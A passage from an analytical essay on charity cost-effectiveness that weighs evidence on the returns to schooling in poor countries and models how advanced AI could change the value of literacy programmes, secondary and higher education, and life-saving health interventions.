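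The scholarships may have done more for the next generation. J-PAL's *Multigenerational Benefits to Secondary Schooling in Ghana* reports that 2.2% of the children of female winners died before age three, compared with 4% of other women's children. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 15 if the scholarships had no effect. The female winners' children also scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests at ages five and seven, a bigger gain than their mothers made. In *Intergenerational Impacts of Secondary Education*, Duflo, Dupas and colleagues (2024) think the main reason is that educated mothers know more about keeping children healthy and stimulating their minds. They found no such benefit for the children of male winners.

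J-PAL estimates that the scholarships cost $23,582 per child's death averted, or $15,184 if only girls receive them. The vaccination grant to New Incentives in Nigeria averted deaths for about $2,100 each, so scholarships are a poor choice if the only goal is to avert deaths, but they also paid for the recipients' education.

### The dispute over publication bias

With an interval that wide, one trial can't settle the question, so economists also study laws that raise the school-leaving age. Children born just after the cut-off get more schooling than children born just before it, for reasons unrelated to talent or family money. Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, collected 79 estimates of this kind from 53 papers. The average estimate is that an extra year of school raises earnings by 8.2%, but Clark and Nielsen think the true figure is between 0% and 3%.

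Clark and Nielsen found that the least precise studies report the largest gains, as would be expected if studies with imprecise, unimpressive results tend to go unpublished. They fitted a line to the estimates and extended it to a hypothetical study with no error, which gave a return of about 3%. They also found a cluster of estimates between 0% and 4% but very few below zero. If the true return were small, chance alone should produce many negative estimates. They suspect that researchers abandoned such results, or that journals rejected them, because hardly anyone believes school makes people poorer.

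Crawfurd (2026), in a reply also called *The Returns to Education*, reanalysed Clark and Nielsen's data for the Center for Global Development and estimated a return of 5–6%. The line that gives 3% weights every study equally. Giving more weight to more precise studies, as is standard, raises that estimate to 6.5%. Crawfurd also tested the argument about missing negative results by applying Clark and Nielsen's procedure to 200 simulated sets of studies, with a true average return of 6% and no studies missing. The procedure typically gave 2.75%.

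Crawfurd's argument is stronger, but many of the methods that give about 6% put too much weight on a few estimates. Under the simplest weighting by precision, two estimates carry 55% of the total weight, according to a footnote in Clark and Nielsen. Methods that spread the weight more evenly give about 5%, and an unweighted method gives 2.6%. The disagreement has also narrowed slightly, since Clark and Nielsen (2024), a draft of *The Returns to Education*, had put the corrected return close to zero.

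This evidence is a weak guide to rural Malawi. Only 14 of the 53 papers cover countries outside the West, and none covers a country in sub-Saharan Africa. The average return was higher in poor and middle-income countries (11.3%) than in rich ones (6.6%), but the estimates were also much less precise, and the difference disappeared once Clark and Nielsen allowed for that.

### From test scores to income

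A literacy programme helps children learn more in the years of school they already get, so an analyst needs to know how much higher test scores raise later earnings. Founders Pledge's *Education*, by Vadim Albinsky, combines five kinds of evidence on this. One study found that a better American teacher raised pupils' test scores by 0.1 standard deviations and their later incomes by 1.2%, which implies a 12% gain per standard deviation.

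| Evidence | Income gain per standard deviation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better classrooms and more school spending in the United States | 12% | A rich country with far more skilled jobs |
| Vouchers and scholarships in Colombia, Chile and Ghana | 19% | Pupils often got different schools or more years of school too |
| American preschools | 16% | Some very small trials, in a rich country |
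| Comparisons of people's test scores and incomes | 22% | Family background may explain both |
| Comparisons of countries' test scores and growth | 28% | Few countries, and cause is hard to establish |

The average is 19%, and no single study affects it much. Albinsky used the 2.5% gain from Ghana, the latest figure at the time. Replacing it with 11% would raise the average only to about 21%.

Founders Pledge then cuts the 19% to 3.3%, because a new programme may not produce the gains that older ones did. GiveWell makes a similar cut to the income gains from deworming, counting only 13% of what the main study measured. Using a scoring model adapted from GiveWell's, Albinsky rated the evidence for education somewhat higher than that for deworming and scaled the 13% up to 18%. Another model, based on a direct comparison of the two bodies of evidence, gave 17%. Multiplying 19% by the average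 of these, 17.5%, gives 3.3%. Both calculations measure education against deworming, so if GiveWell's 13% is badly wrong, the 3.3% probably is too.

In reviewers' comments that Albinsky published with *Education*, the economist Lant Pritchett offers a rough check on the 19%. A year of school typically goes with about 10% higher pay and raises test scores by about a third of a standard deviation. If the extra pay comes entirely from learning, a gain of a full standard deviation raises pay by about 30%. The same calculation gives 15–18% with Crawfurd's 5–6% per year, which is close to Albinsky's average, and at most 9% with Clark and Nielsen's 0–3%.

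Pritchett was more troubled that gains in test scores often fade within a few years. Lessons that no longer raise someone's test scores at 12 seem unlikely to raise their pay at 30. Albinsky responded by assuming that half of the gain fades within two years and the rest lasts. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy sketched a more sceptical reading, without fully endorsing it. The two studies that Open Philanthropy had examined most closely had become much less convincing, which made him wonder whether the others would too.

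GiveWell gives no value to higher test scores or extra years of school in themselves, and it sees little good evidence that they cause higher earnings or better health. Founders Pledge objects that GiveWell credits vitamin A and vaccines with income gains on weaker direct evidence. This objection seems right, and a best guess of zero is hard to defend. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving are funding a follow-up of Mozambican children who took part in a preschool trial between 2008 and 2010, which should provide some of the missing evidence. The researchers hope to finish collecting data by mid-2027, when the participants will be only 21 to 23.

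### Which error is larger?

In the literacy example, the lessons raise income by 1%. If income rises 3.3% for each standard deviation in test scores, the lessons would have to raise scores by 0.3 standard deviations, which is a lot for $10. Founders Pledge cites a review of 234 education studies in poorer countries, in which the larger studies found an average gain of about 0.1 standard deviations.

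The table changes one assumption at a time. The AI rows use the 15-year lag and the assumption that reading adds nothing to pay once AI has changed incomes.

| Assumption changed | Cost per income doubling |
|---|---|
| None | $46 |
| AI, using the expert survey | $55 |
| AI, using the even mix of forecasts | $76 |
| Half of the income gain comes at other workers' expense | $92 |
| Test scores rise by 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.3 | $140 |
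| Test scores rise by 0.3, with no discount on the 19% | $8 |

Halving the earnings gain to account for other workers' losses raises the cost per unit of benefit as much as assuming that AI will certainly eliminate every benefit after 2047. The discount applied to the 19% estimate matters even more, because without it the programme would appear more than five times as cost-effective. An analyst with limited time might therefore do better to study the evidence on earnings than AI forecasts.

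The AI adjustment still matters, because the errors multiply. If half of the gain comes at other workers' expense and the mixed forecast is right, the programme keeps only about 30% of its value. But Founders Pledge's discount already allows for the possibility that other workers lose out, so analysts who use the 3.3% would count the same doubt twice if they also halved the gain to account for government jobs.

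### How schooling turns into income

The effect of AI on a pupil's future pay depends on why schooling raises pay. In Ghana, scholarship winners were 3.9 percentage points more likely to have a salaried job with a contract than non-winners, of whom only about 8% had one. If such a job is in a private office and consists of reading, writing and arithmetic, AI could do much of it.

A government post depends on budgets and hiring rules as well as skill, so it might outlast the need for the work. Such posts can also protect people in a downturn. Duflo and colleagues found that during Ghana's lockdown in April 2020, female scholarship winners earned 55% more than other women, a much bigger gap than in normal times.

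Schooling can also help people who never get a salaried job. A farmer who can read the instructions on a bag of fertiliser may grow more, and one who can check a trader's sums may get a better price, though a voice assistant on a phone could help with both. The Ghana trial measured total earnings, so it can't show how much of the gain came from work outside salaried jobs.

The men in the trial gained little from migration. Winners were 11 percentage points more likely than non-winners to have tried to find work in a big city, but by 2023 they were no more likely to live in one. If AI reduces the number of city jobs, it may remove an opportunity that few of them were getting.

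School may also teach habits that employers value. Founders Pledge reports that in an American study of kindergarten classes, effort and initiative could explain about 30% of the later income gain, even though the gains in test scores had mostly faded. Habits such as reliability might still raise earnings after employers stop paying for arithmetic skills.

The health benefits of schooling don't depend on wages. A mother who knows when a fever is dangerous can protect her child whatever happens to the job market. Founders Pledge leaves these benefits out of its estimate because the evidence is thinner and it expects far fewer children to be dying by the time today's pupils are parents.

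The mix will differ between programmes. Secondary school made nursing college possible for some Ghanaian women, but most eight-year-olds in a reading programme will never get that far, so more of their gain probably comes from farming and small trade. No study shows how a reading programme's 1% divides between these routes, so the analyst has to guess. Even a rough split lets the analyst apply a different after-arrival multiplier to each part.

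## What schooling might be worth after AGI

The after-arrival multiplier for schooling depends on the pay gap that will remain between people with more education and similar people with less. Because the model counts percentage gains, a general rise or fall in wages doesn't change the multiplier. So an analyst needs to estimate how AI will affect the pay gap, and then how much of people's income will still come from work.

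### How AI can raise or lower a clerk's pay

Suppose a clerk at a wholesaler in Lilongwe, Malawi, spends an hour on the paperwork for each order and another hour dealing with the customer, and so completes four orders in an eight-hour day. Each order is worth $2 to the firm, so competition between employers pushes the clerk's pay up to about $8 a day. A labourer who can't read earns $5, so being able to read raises pay by about 60%.

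Now suppose AI does the paperwork for almost nothing, so the clerk can handle eight orders a day. If each order is still worth $2, the clerk earns $16 a day, and reading raises pay by 220%. But the price will probably fall, because rival wholesalers can use the same AI. At $1.25 an order, the clerk still earns $10 a day. Below $1, the clerk earns less than before AI.

If AI can then also deal with customers, and handle a whole order for 50 cents, no firm will pay a person more than that per order. At eight orders a day, the clerk would earn $4. The clerk would earn more as a labourer, and being able to read would add nothing to the clerk's wage.

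The pay gap between clerks and labourers can also close while clerks still have jobs. Once AI does the paperwork, the only task left to clerks is talking to customers. If people who can't read do that equally well, labourers will apply for clerks' jobs until both kinds of work pay the same. AI makes schooling more valuable only if the tasks it leaves to people require schooling.

*Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (Bloom, Prettner and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general condition. In its model, robots replace workers without degrees and AI replaces graduates. AI narrows the pay gap if employers can swap AI for graduates more easily than they can swap less-educated workers for graduates. The elasticity of substitution measures this ease, and the paper's illustration sets it at 2 for AI and 1.5 for less-educated workers. Graduates start out earning twice as much as other workers.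 By the time the stock of AI is worth twice as much as the stock of industrial robots, they earn about 1.5 times as much. Measured in income doublings, the gain from a degree has fallen by 40%, a multiplier of 0.6. But the elasticity of 2 is an assumption. If it were 1.5, AI wouldn't change the gap, and more robots would widen it.

AI could also mislead analysts about which skills to teach. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a skill that AI makes both easier to teach and less valuable at work. A school that adopts AI tutors might report excellent test scores in that skill. An analyst who multiplied those scores by today's return to schooling would overestimate the benefits, and the error would grow as the tutors improved.

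### What happens when AI can do everything

Wages can rise even when the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They think more automation would raise wages in all 12 industrialised countries they studied. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises wages by 0.35% and output by 1.38%, so workers earn more but receive a smaller share of income.

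Those estimates concern fairly small steps in automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models full automation. It splits work into many small tasks, and machines take over those that require the least computation first. The economy needs every task, so while only people can do some of them and capital is plentiful, labour is scarce and well paid. When few such tasks remain, too many people compete for them, and wages collapse to what a machine would earn for the same work.

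In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI simulation, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, and wages start growing again around year 9, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce. Korinek and Suh also find that if automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever.

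Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI can do all valuable work, but reaches a less gloomy conclusion. Computing power, or compute, is finite at any moment, so a person who does a job saves the compute that a machine would have used. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes α units of compute, and each unit can produce *A* dollars of output elsewhere, that person can earn up to α*A* dollars an hour. Compute keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't, so labour's share of income falls to zero. But total wages are no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AGI and producing as they did before.

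These results conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has workers but no machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with a large stock of capital that makes them more productive, and they lose that advantage when capital can work without them. Real workers already have machines, so a fall in wages seems possible even if Restrepo's argument is right.

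Restrepo also grants that the argument fails if production depends on something else that is scarce, such as land. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income to their model, wages peak after about ten years and eventually collapse, even though there are always some tasks that machines can't do. In a farming country, a family that owns its fields might gain from rising land values while its landless neighbours lose their wages.

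*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), which is mainly about the risk of human extinction, divides production into physical action and the instructions that guide it. If machines can supply only some of the instructions, human thinking is the bottleneck, and growth still depends on making people more productive. If machines can supply all of them, the economy grows at the rate compute does, historically 20–30% a year. People then find work only where they are cheaper than machines, and Growiec and Prettner expect that eventually there will be no such work.

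| Model | Main assumption | Wages | Labour share | Extra pay for skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | AI replaces graduates, robots replace others | Graduates' wages fall | Not estimated | Falls if AI replaces graduates easily |
| Korinek and Suh (AGI simulations) | Machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years | Rise, then collapse | Falls towards zero | Lasts only for people who can do what machines can't |
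| Restrepo | Enough compute can do any work | Total no lower than before AGI, though some workers lose | Falls to zero | Depends on the compute needed to replace each skill |
| Growiec and Prettner (full automation) | Machines can do all thinking | People must undercut machines | Falls towards zero | Unchanged, by assumption |

The last column matters most for schooling, but it is the one the models are least useful for. In Growiec and Prettner's equation, someone with 1% more human capital supplies 1% more thinking, with or without full automation, so the percentage gain persists by assumption. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Those whose skills machines have overtaken earn the same as a machine, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more.

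School doesn't necessarily move people towards the top, because complexity here means the amount of computation a machine needs, which has little to do with what people find difficult. Korinek and Suh note that walking over uneven ground takes far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. Restrepo's formula has the same implication. Suppose a machine could cheaply replace a man's paperwork, but not his ability to carry sacks up a muddy hillside. He would earn most by carrying sacks, and so would a neighbour who never learned to read. Korinek and Suh add that when machines overtake two workers with the same skills, the one with more human capital loses more.

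### Young and educated workers so far

AI may already be changing the jobs that schooling leads to. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

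The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and base pay has barely changed. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. This is roughly what we would expect from the clerk example.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. It also shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean something else has hurt graduate jobs, or that AI hurts them because they rely on what people learn in school.

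Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a national household survey and didn't find it. They compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the previous four summers, and with the trends for older graduates and for young people without degrees, and found no significant relative increase. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant relative increase.

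Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a junior analyst's job may end up working in a shop, which doesn't count as unemployment but does reduce the return to the degree. Suppose half of graduates get a job that pays double what they would otherwise earn. If AI reduces that share by 19%, to 40.5%, the average gain in income doublings also falls by 19%, even though neither job pays any less. The multiplier would be about 0.8. This only illustrates how large the effect might be, since other causes may explain much of the American gap.

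There is also some evidence that AI tools do more for people with less schooling. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that educated workers earn more overall, but that the extra pay linked to AI exposure shrinks as education rises. It is also smaller in crowded job markets and disappears as more people start using the tools, so using AI may raise pay mainly while few people use it. This evidence is a correlation from one rich city, so it supports lowering the multiplier for higher education only slightly.

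### How far this applies to poor countries

The American payroll data cover full-time employees, few of whom work for firms with fewer than ten staff. Most Malawians farm or trade informally, and few of the young people in the Ghanaian scholarship trial had a salaried job with a contract. A collapse in junior office jobs would therefore directly affect few of the literacy programme's pupils, but many of those who finish secondary school or university.

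The likely mechanism may still carry over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down, which is most of what schools teach, and complements knowledge gained from experience. An experienced farmer knows which corner of her field floods, and an AI system can tell her how much fertiliser to use, which she might otherwise have read on the bag. If AI affects farming this way, it would raise her productivity while reducing how much schooling adds to it.

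Low wages give some protection from automation. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) divides the world into 17 regions and makes automation proceed ten times as fast as usual. American output is 71% higher by 2050 than it would otherwise have been, but world output hardly changes. Firms in places with cheap labour and expensive capital keep their old methods, and even China doesn't adopt the most advanced technology until 2046. Investors move their money to countries that automate, which slows growth in Africa and India. In this model, a poor country could keep its existing jobs, and the pay gaps between them, while becoming poorer than it would have been without AI.

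This protection is much weaker for office work. Benzell and Ye assume that automation requires a lot of capital. That is true of robots that carry sacks, but a firm in Lilongwe can rent AI from abroad. An AI system that did all of the clerk's work for $20 a month would cost less than a dollar per working day, compared with $8 for the clerk. So AI could remove the extra pay for secondary schooling in Malawi well before it changes what farm labourers earn.

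Self-employed people are in a better position than clerks in one respect, because no employer can replace them and keep the savings. A market trader who uses AI to forecast demand keeps the extra profit, at least until her competitors do the same. Whether reading still gives her an advantage depends on whether a trader who can't read could use the same tool.

### Do people need to read to use AI?

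Basic literacy might become more valuable if people need it to use AI. Suppose the literacy programme's average gain of 1% comes from the one pupil in 20 who learns to read because of the lessons and so earns 20% more. Suppose AI then raises incomes by 30% for anyone who can make full use of it. The multiplier depends on how well AI works for people who can't read.

| What AI does for people who can't read | Reader's income advantage | Multiplier |
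|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 2.4 |
| Raises their incomes by 15% | 36% | 1.7 |
| Raises their incomes by 30%, as for readers | 20% | 1.0 |
| Raises their incomes to the same level as readers' | 0% | 0 |

(The multiplier compares the gains in income doublings, so the first row is ln 1.56/ln 1.2.)

The first row could describe the next few years in places where AI works badly in the local language or only through text. It is implausible after AGI, because AGI could surely read a fertiliser label through a phone's camera and explain it aloud in Chichewa. An analyst who thinks reading will help people use chatbots in the 2030s should therefore raise the ordinary earnings gain for those years, not the after-arrival multiplier.

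Readers might keep some advantage even then. Reading is faster than listening, works when the phone is dead, and lets people check what a machine has told them and learn other things that may turn out to matter. But the last row is a serious possibility, because most of what a farmer or small trader reads is short and practical, and a talking phone could handle nearly all of it.

### When wages are only part of income

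After AGI, people may receive much of their income from government transfers or from owning capital. If wages make up a share *s* of someone's income, and schooling doesn't affect the rest, a 1% rise in wages raises their income by *s*%. Measured in doublings of income, this gain is ln(1 + 0.01*s*)/ln 2.

| Wage share *s* | Rise in income | Income doublings per year | Literacy programme's cost per doubling |
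|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0144 | $46 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.0072 | $92 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0014 | $461 |

The last column applies the wage share to the pupils' whole working lives, whereas a full model would apply it only to the years after AI has changed their incomes.

The relevant labour share is the pupil's own. Restrepo's labour share of zero means that nearly all of the world's income goes to the owners of compute, but a Malawian who owns no compute and receives no transfers still gets all their income from work, so their *s* is 1. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. Malawi has very little compute to share out, so the money, which nobody has promised, would probably have to come from abroad.

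If transfers do arrive, a low multiplier is a sign that people are better off. Someone with an *s* of 0.1 who earns $500 a year also receives $4,500 from other sources. Reading matters less to her because she is no longer poor. If wages collapse and no transfers arrive, *s* stays at 1, and a percentage gain in pay is worth as much as before. The model therefore gives schooling more value in the worse of these two futures.

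Income from farming or trading isn't a wage, so the analyst should let *s* stand for the share of income that schooling raises, including extra crops or profit. The gain from schooling also depends on how transfers are designed. If the government reduces a transfer by 50 cents for every extra dollar someone earns, the gain halves again.

### Benefits outside work

Some benefits of schooling, unlike higher wages, would survive even if nobody had a job. One example is the lower death rate among the children of Ghana's female scholarship winners. AI could reduce this advantage by giving every mother good medical advice, and better medicine would reduce it further by leaving fewer deaths to prevent.

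Educated parents might become more important to their children's development. In *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, Wei and Zhou (2026) distinguish between children who use AI as a tutor and those who let it do their schoolwork. They cite experiments in which students who used AI for homework got better marks on it but did worse in later exams without AI. In their model, the harm from handing over the work is greatest for young children, and whether it happens depends on supervision at home and at school. Educated parents may be better at supervising, though Wei and Zhou think supervision is only loosely related to parents' education. Their paper is theoretical, so it gives no figure to use in a cost-effectiveness model.

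Reading also gives people some independence. A woman who can read her own messages, loan agreement and medical results doesn't have to show them to a son or a neighbour. AI could offer her the same privacy, as long as she trusts the company that runs it. Fraud is a stronger reason to expect reading to keep its value. AI makes it easy to imitate an official or a relative over the phone, and someone who can't read the payment screen has to trust the caller. Reading gives people another way to check what the caller says, though it won't stop every fraud.

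Analysts should put these benefits in a separate row with its own multiplier. Suppose they are worth a fifth as much as the income gains today and keep their full value after AI. If the income gains fall to 20% of their current value, the programme keeps (0.2 + 0.2)/1.2, or a third, of its value. The new row should leave out any losses from fraud that the income estimate already counts.

### Multipliers for each level of schooling

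The multiplier for income gains is approximately *k* × *s*, where *k* is the share of the percentage pay gain that remains. The values below are for a poor country after AI has transformed its economy. They are judgements, but each has some basis.

| Level of schooling | Pay gain that survives (*k*) | Wage share (*s*) | Central multiplier | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic literacy and numeracy | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 to 1.7 |
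| Secondary | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Higher | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 to 1.5 |

The wage share of 0.8 is the expected value given a two in three chance that no significant transfers arrive and a one in three chance that they make up 60% of income.

For basic literacy, a *k* of 0.75 is based on a 40% chance that AI helps everyone equally, a 40% chance that it replaces the need to read, and a 20% chance that readers gain twice as much from it. The top of the range is the multiplier in the last case.

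In Ghana, government jobs accounted for roughly half of the income gain from secondary schooling. If those jobs survive and the rest of the gain disappears, *k* is 0.5. An analyst who has already excluded government jobs from the gain, because they come at other applicants' expense, should use a lower figure, perhaps 0.3.

For higher education, the American payroll data and Bloom and colleagues' illustration suggest multipliers of 0.6 to 0.8 while AI can do only part of graduates' work. Full automation could reduce the gain to zero. Weighting the two cases equally gives a *k* of about 0.4. The top of the range for both secondary and higher education comes from the clerk whose pay rises from $8 to $10, which increases the gain from schooling, measured in doublings of income, by about half.

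With the even mix of AI forecasts and a 15-year lag, the literacy programme loses 39% of its value if reading is worth nothing after AI, but about 16% with a multiplier of 0.6. At 0.6, the cost per income doubling is $55, almost exactly GiveWell's threshold. The funding decision on this forecast therefore depends on whether the multiplier is slightly above or below 0.6, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. With the expert survey alone, the programme loses only about 6% and meets the threshold.

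A fairly cheap experiment could improve the estimate for literacy. Researchers could give the same voice assistant to farmers and traders who can read and those who can't, then see whether the income gap between them grows or shrinks. If the gap disappeared within a few years, the multiplier should be close to zero.

For secondary and higher education, the best early evidence will probably come from pay and hiring in cities such as Accra and Nairobi. If the hiring gap for young Americans spreads to experienced workers, or begins to reduce base pay, analysts should lower the multiplier for higher education. Surveying the Ghanaian scholarship winners again could show whether their gains outside government jobs last as AI spreads. Analysts should keep the wage share close to 1 until people in poor countries start receiving regular payments from AI profits.

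## Programmes that save lives or prevent lasting harm

AI could make saving a child's life more valuable, even if it makes reading lessons less valuable. If AI improves medicine and raises incomes over the next few decades, a five-year-old who survives malaria in 2028 will have a longer and better life than we would predict from today's statistics.

Life expectancy has already risen sharply in some places without AI. *'Cataclysmic' aid cuts offer chance to rethink future, not recreate past* (Gawel, 2025) cites Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, on Malawi, where life expectancy at birth rose from around 42 years in 2000 to well over 60 today. An analyst who used the 2000 figures to value a child's life would have counted too few years.

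### Sixty years of life, with and without AI

Suppose a programme saves a five-year-old for $5,000, and the child lives another 60 years. GiveWell values saving the child at 134 income doublings, about 2.2 per year of life, so the programme costs $37 per doubling. AI can change this estimate in three ways. The probabilities below are only for illustration.

1. There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in year 20. The child then loses 40 of the 60 years, which lowers the average to 56.
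2. There is a 20% chance that AI improves medicine enough to give the child 30 extra years. This raises the average to 62.
3. In those same good futures, the child's income is ten times higher from year 20 onwards. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income makes a year of life worth one more income doubling. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so each later year is worth about 5.6 instead of 2.2.

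| Assumptions | Expected life-years | Value in income doublings | Cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 134 | $37 |
| Risk of catastrophe | 56 | 125 | $40 |
| Also a chance of longer life | 62 | 138 | $36 |
| Also higher incomes in the good futures | 62 | 185 | $27 |

Higher incomes make the largest difference to the value of these programmes. They don't change the value of raising a pupil's later income by 1%, because the pupil would have been richer anyway. But they make it more valuable to save a child from malaria, because the child would otherwise not have lived to benefit from them. Lower incomes have the opposite effect: if AI halves incomes in Malawi by destroying its export jobs, each later year of life is worth 1.2 doublings instead of 2.2.

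Some people expect AI to lengthen lives by far more than 30 years. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supposes that rejuvenation treatments could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Even a 1% chance of this adds 13 years to a child's life expectancy. Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that AI kills everyone in 20 years, and a 5% chance of a 1,400-year life, should expect a saved child to live 89 more years on average.

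It would be unwise to base a grant on that figure, because it depends almost entirely on how much the analyst values very distant years. With no discounting, a 1,400-year life is worth 23 times as much as a 60-year one. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year it is worth 1.8 times as much, and at 4% about 1.1 times. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, which suggests that extra years become less valuable as life gets longer. An analyst could reasonably use a gain of a few decades in the main estimate and report the extreme case separately.

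### What a lump sum hides

GiveWell's model gives each death averted a single value based on the person's age, rather than having a row for each year of life saved. The value is 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a 40-year-old. GiveWell based these values on earlier staff judgements, a survey of about 2,000 people in Ghana and Kenya, and another of about 70 donors. The surveys took place in 2019 and 2020, and respondents were presumably picturing an ordinary lifetime.

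This makes it easy to forget that most of the benefit lies decades away. GiveWell discounts later income but not deaths averted, apart from a 0.5% rate that Joshi found in the New Incentives model. That rate applies to deaths that vaccines will prevent in future, not to the years of life that follow. GiveWell also discounts future disability. In a post on moral weights (GiveWell, 2025), it says it does so because the future is uncertain, including "possible fundamental changes" that would make a programme ineffective. So it discounts the later years of walking normally for a child cured of clubfoot, but not the later years of life for a child saved from malaria.

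Kudymowa and Hu recommended discounting health benefits only for this kind of uncertainty. At GiveWell's annual rate of 1.4%, 60 years of life would count as about 40.

The inconsistency gets worse if an analyst shortens the horizon because of AI. Without a cut-off, saving a child in the example costs $37 per doubling and the literacy programme costs $46. If the analyst stops counting earnings in 2047 but leaves the lump sum alone, the literacy programme's cost rises to $92 and the cost of saving a child stays at $37. If the analyst also stops counting years of life in 2047, only 20 of the 60 years remain and the cost of saving a child rises to $112, which makes the literacy programme look like the better choice.

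Instead of either comparison, the analyst should apply the same AI futures to both programmes but allow a different after-arrival multiplier for each. Cutting off the years of life assumes that the child dies in 2047. If AI does all the paid work, reading may add nothing to anyone's income, but the child is still alive. Only a catastrophe that kills everyone brings both multipliers to zero.

Analysts who want to keep GiveWell's age weights can multiply the lump sum by the ratio of expected life-years with AI to expected life-years without it. With the figures above, this gives 134 × 62/60, or about 138. GiveWell has avoided adjustments of this kind. *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* says that accounting for life expectancy after treatment raises difficult moral questions. An obvious one is whether a child's life should count for less in a country where people die younger.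 An AI adjustment could make this problem worse by favouring children in countries that will get new medicines first. Using the same adjustment everywhere would avoid that but be somewhat less accurate.

### Harm that later medicine might undo

Preventing permanent injury is like saving a life in that the benefits last for as long as the person lives. Cowen argues that AI makes it more valuable to prevent permanent harm, such as lead poisoning or malnutrition, but his argument relies on people living with the damage for longer. The Taipei Times column describes a scenario in which new medicines add ten years to people's lives.

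The effect is fairly small on Cowen's numbers. If the damage would have lasted 60 years and now lasts 70, preventing it is worth 17% more. Cowen also gives no evidence that the damage will remain irreversible. If a new treatment repaired it in year 30, preventing it today would avert 30 years of harm rather than 60. That reduction is three times the ten years added by longer life, so on these numbers AI makes preventing lead poisoning more valuable only if medicine is more than three times as likely to lengthen life as to repair the brain.

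Which of these is more likely depends on how capable AI becomes. Better drugs for heart disease could add ten years to people's lives without doing anything for lead poisoning. But Bostrom imagines superintelligent AI curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing lost neurons, and medicine that could do that might also repair damage from lead, though it wouldn't replace the education a 35-year-old had missed.

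| Harm | Could later treatment undo it? | How better AI medicine changes the value of preventing it now |
|---|---|---|
| Death in childhood | No | Raises it |
| Brain damage from lead | Not with today's drugs, but perhaps with brain repair | Could go either way |
| Stunted growth from malnutrition | Partly in childhood, very little in adulthood | Probably raises it |
| Clubfoot | Yes, though years of disability are already lost | Lowers it slightly |
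| Cancer decades from now | Perhaps, before it kills | Lowers it |

Lead also causes widespread damage to both health and the economy, mostly in low- and middle-income countries (Oehlsen 2024, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*). It lowers intelligence, which reduces earnings, and AI could make that loss smaller for the same reasons it could make schooling less valuable. The analyst should give the lost earnings a multiplier like the one for schooling, and count the damage to health separately.

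For reversible problems, the harm people suffer while they wait can exceed the savings Cowen expects from AI. If a problem does $1 billion worth of harm a year, and waiting ten years cuts the cost of fixing it from $10 billion to $5 billion, then waiting saves $5 billion but allows $10 billion worth of harm.

### Will poor countries get new medicines sooner?

Even without an AI boom, many new treatments are on the way. CIH (2024) estimates that the current pipeline for infectious diseases and maternal health will produce around 450 new products before 2050. AI matters to the extent that it adds to these products or makes them available sooner.

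AI is clearly speeding up the early stages of research. For *Can AI Democratize the Global Fight Against Malaria?*, Sassmannshausen (2025) interviewed Jeremy Burrows, who leads drug discovery at Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), a non-profit that develops malaria drugs. MMV trained a model on test results for millions of compounds. Chemists who use it to choose what to test find active compounds about ten times as often. A newer tool, dd4gh, can narrow thousands of possible designs to about 20 worth making, and prioritises those whose ingredients African laboratories can get quickly.

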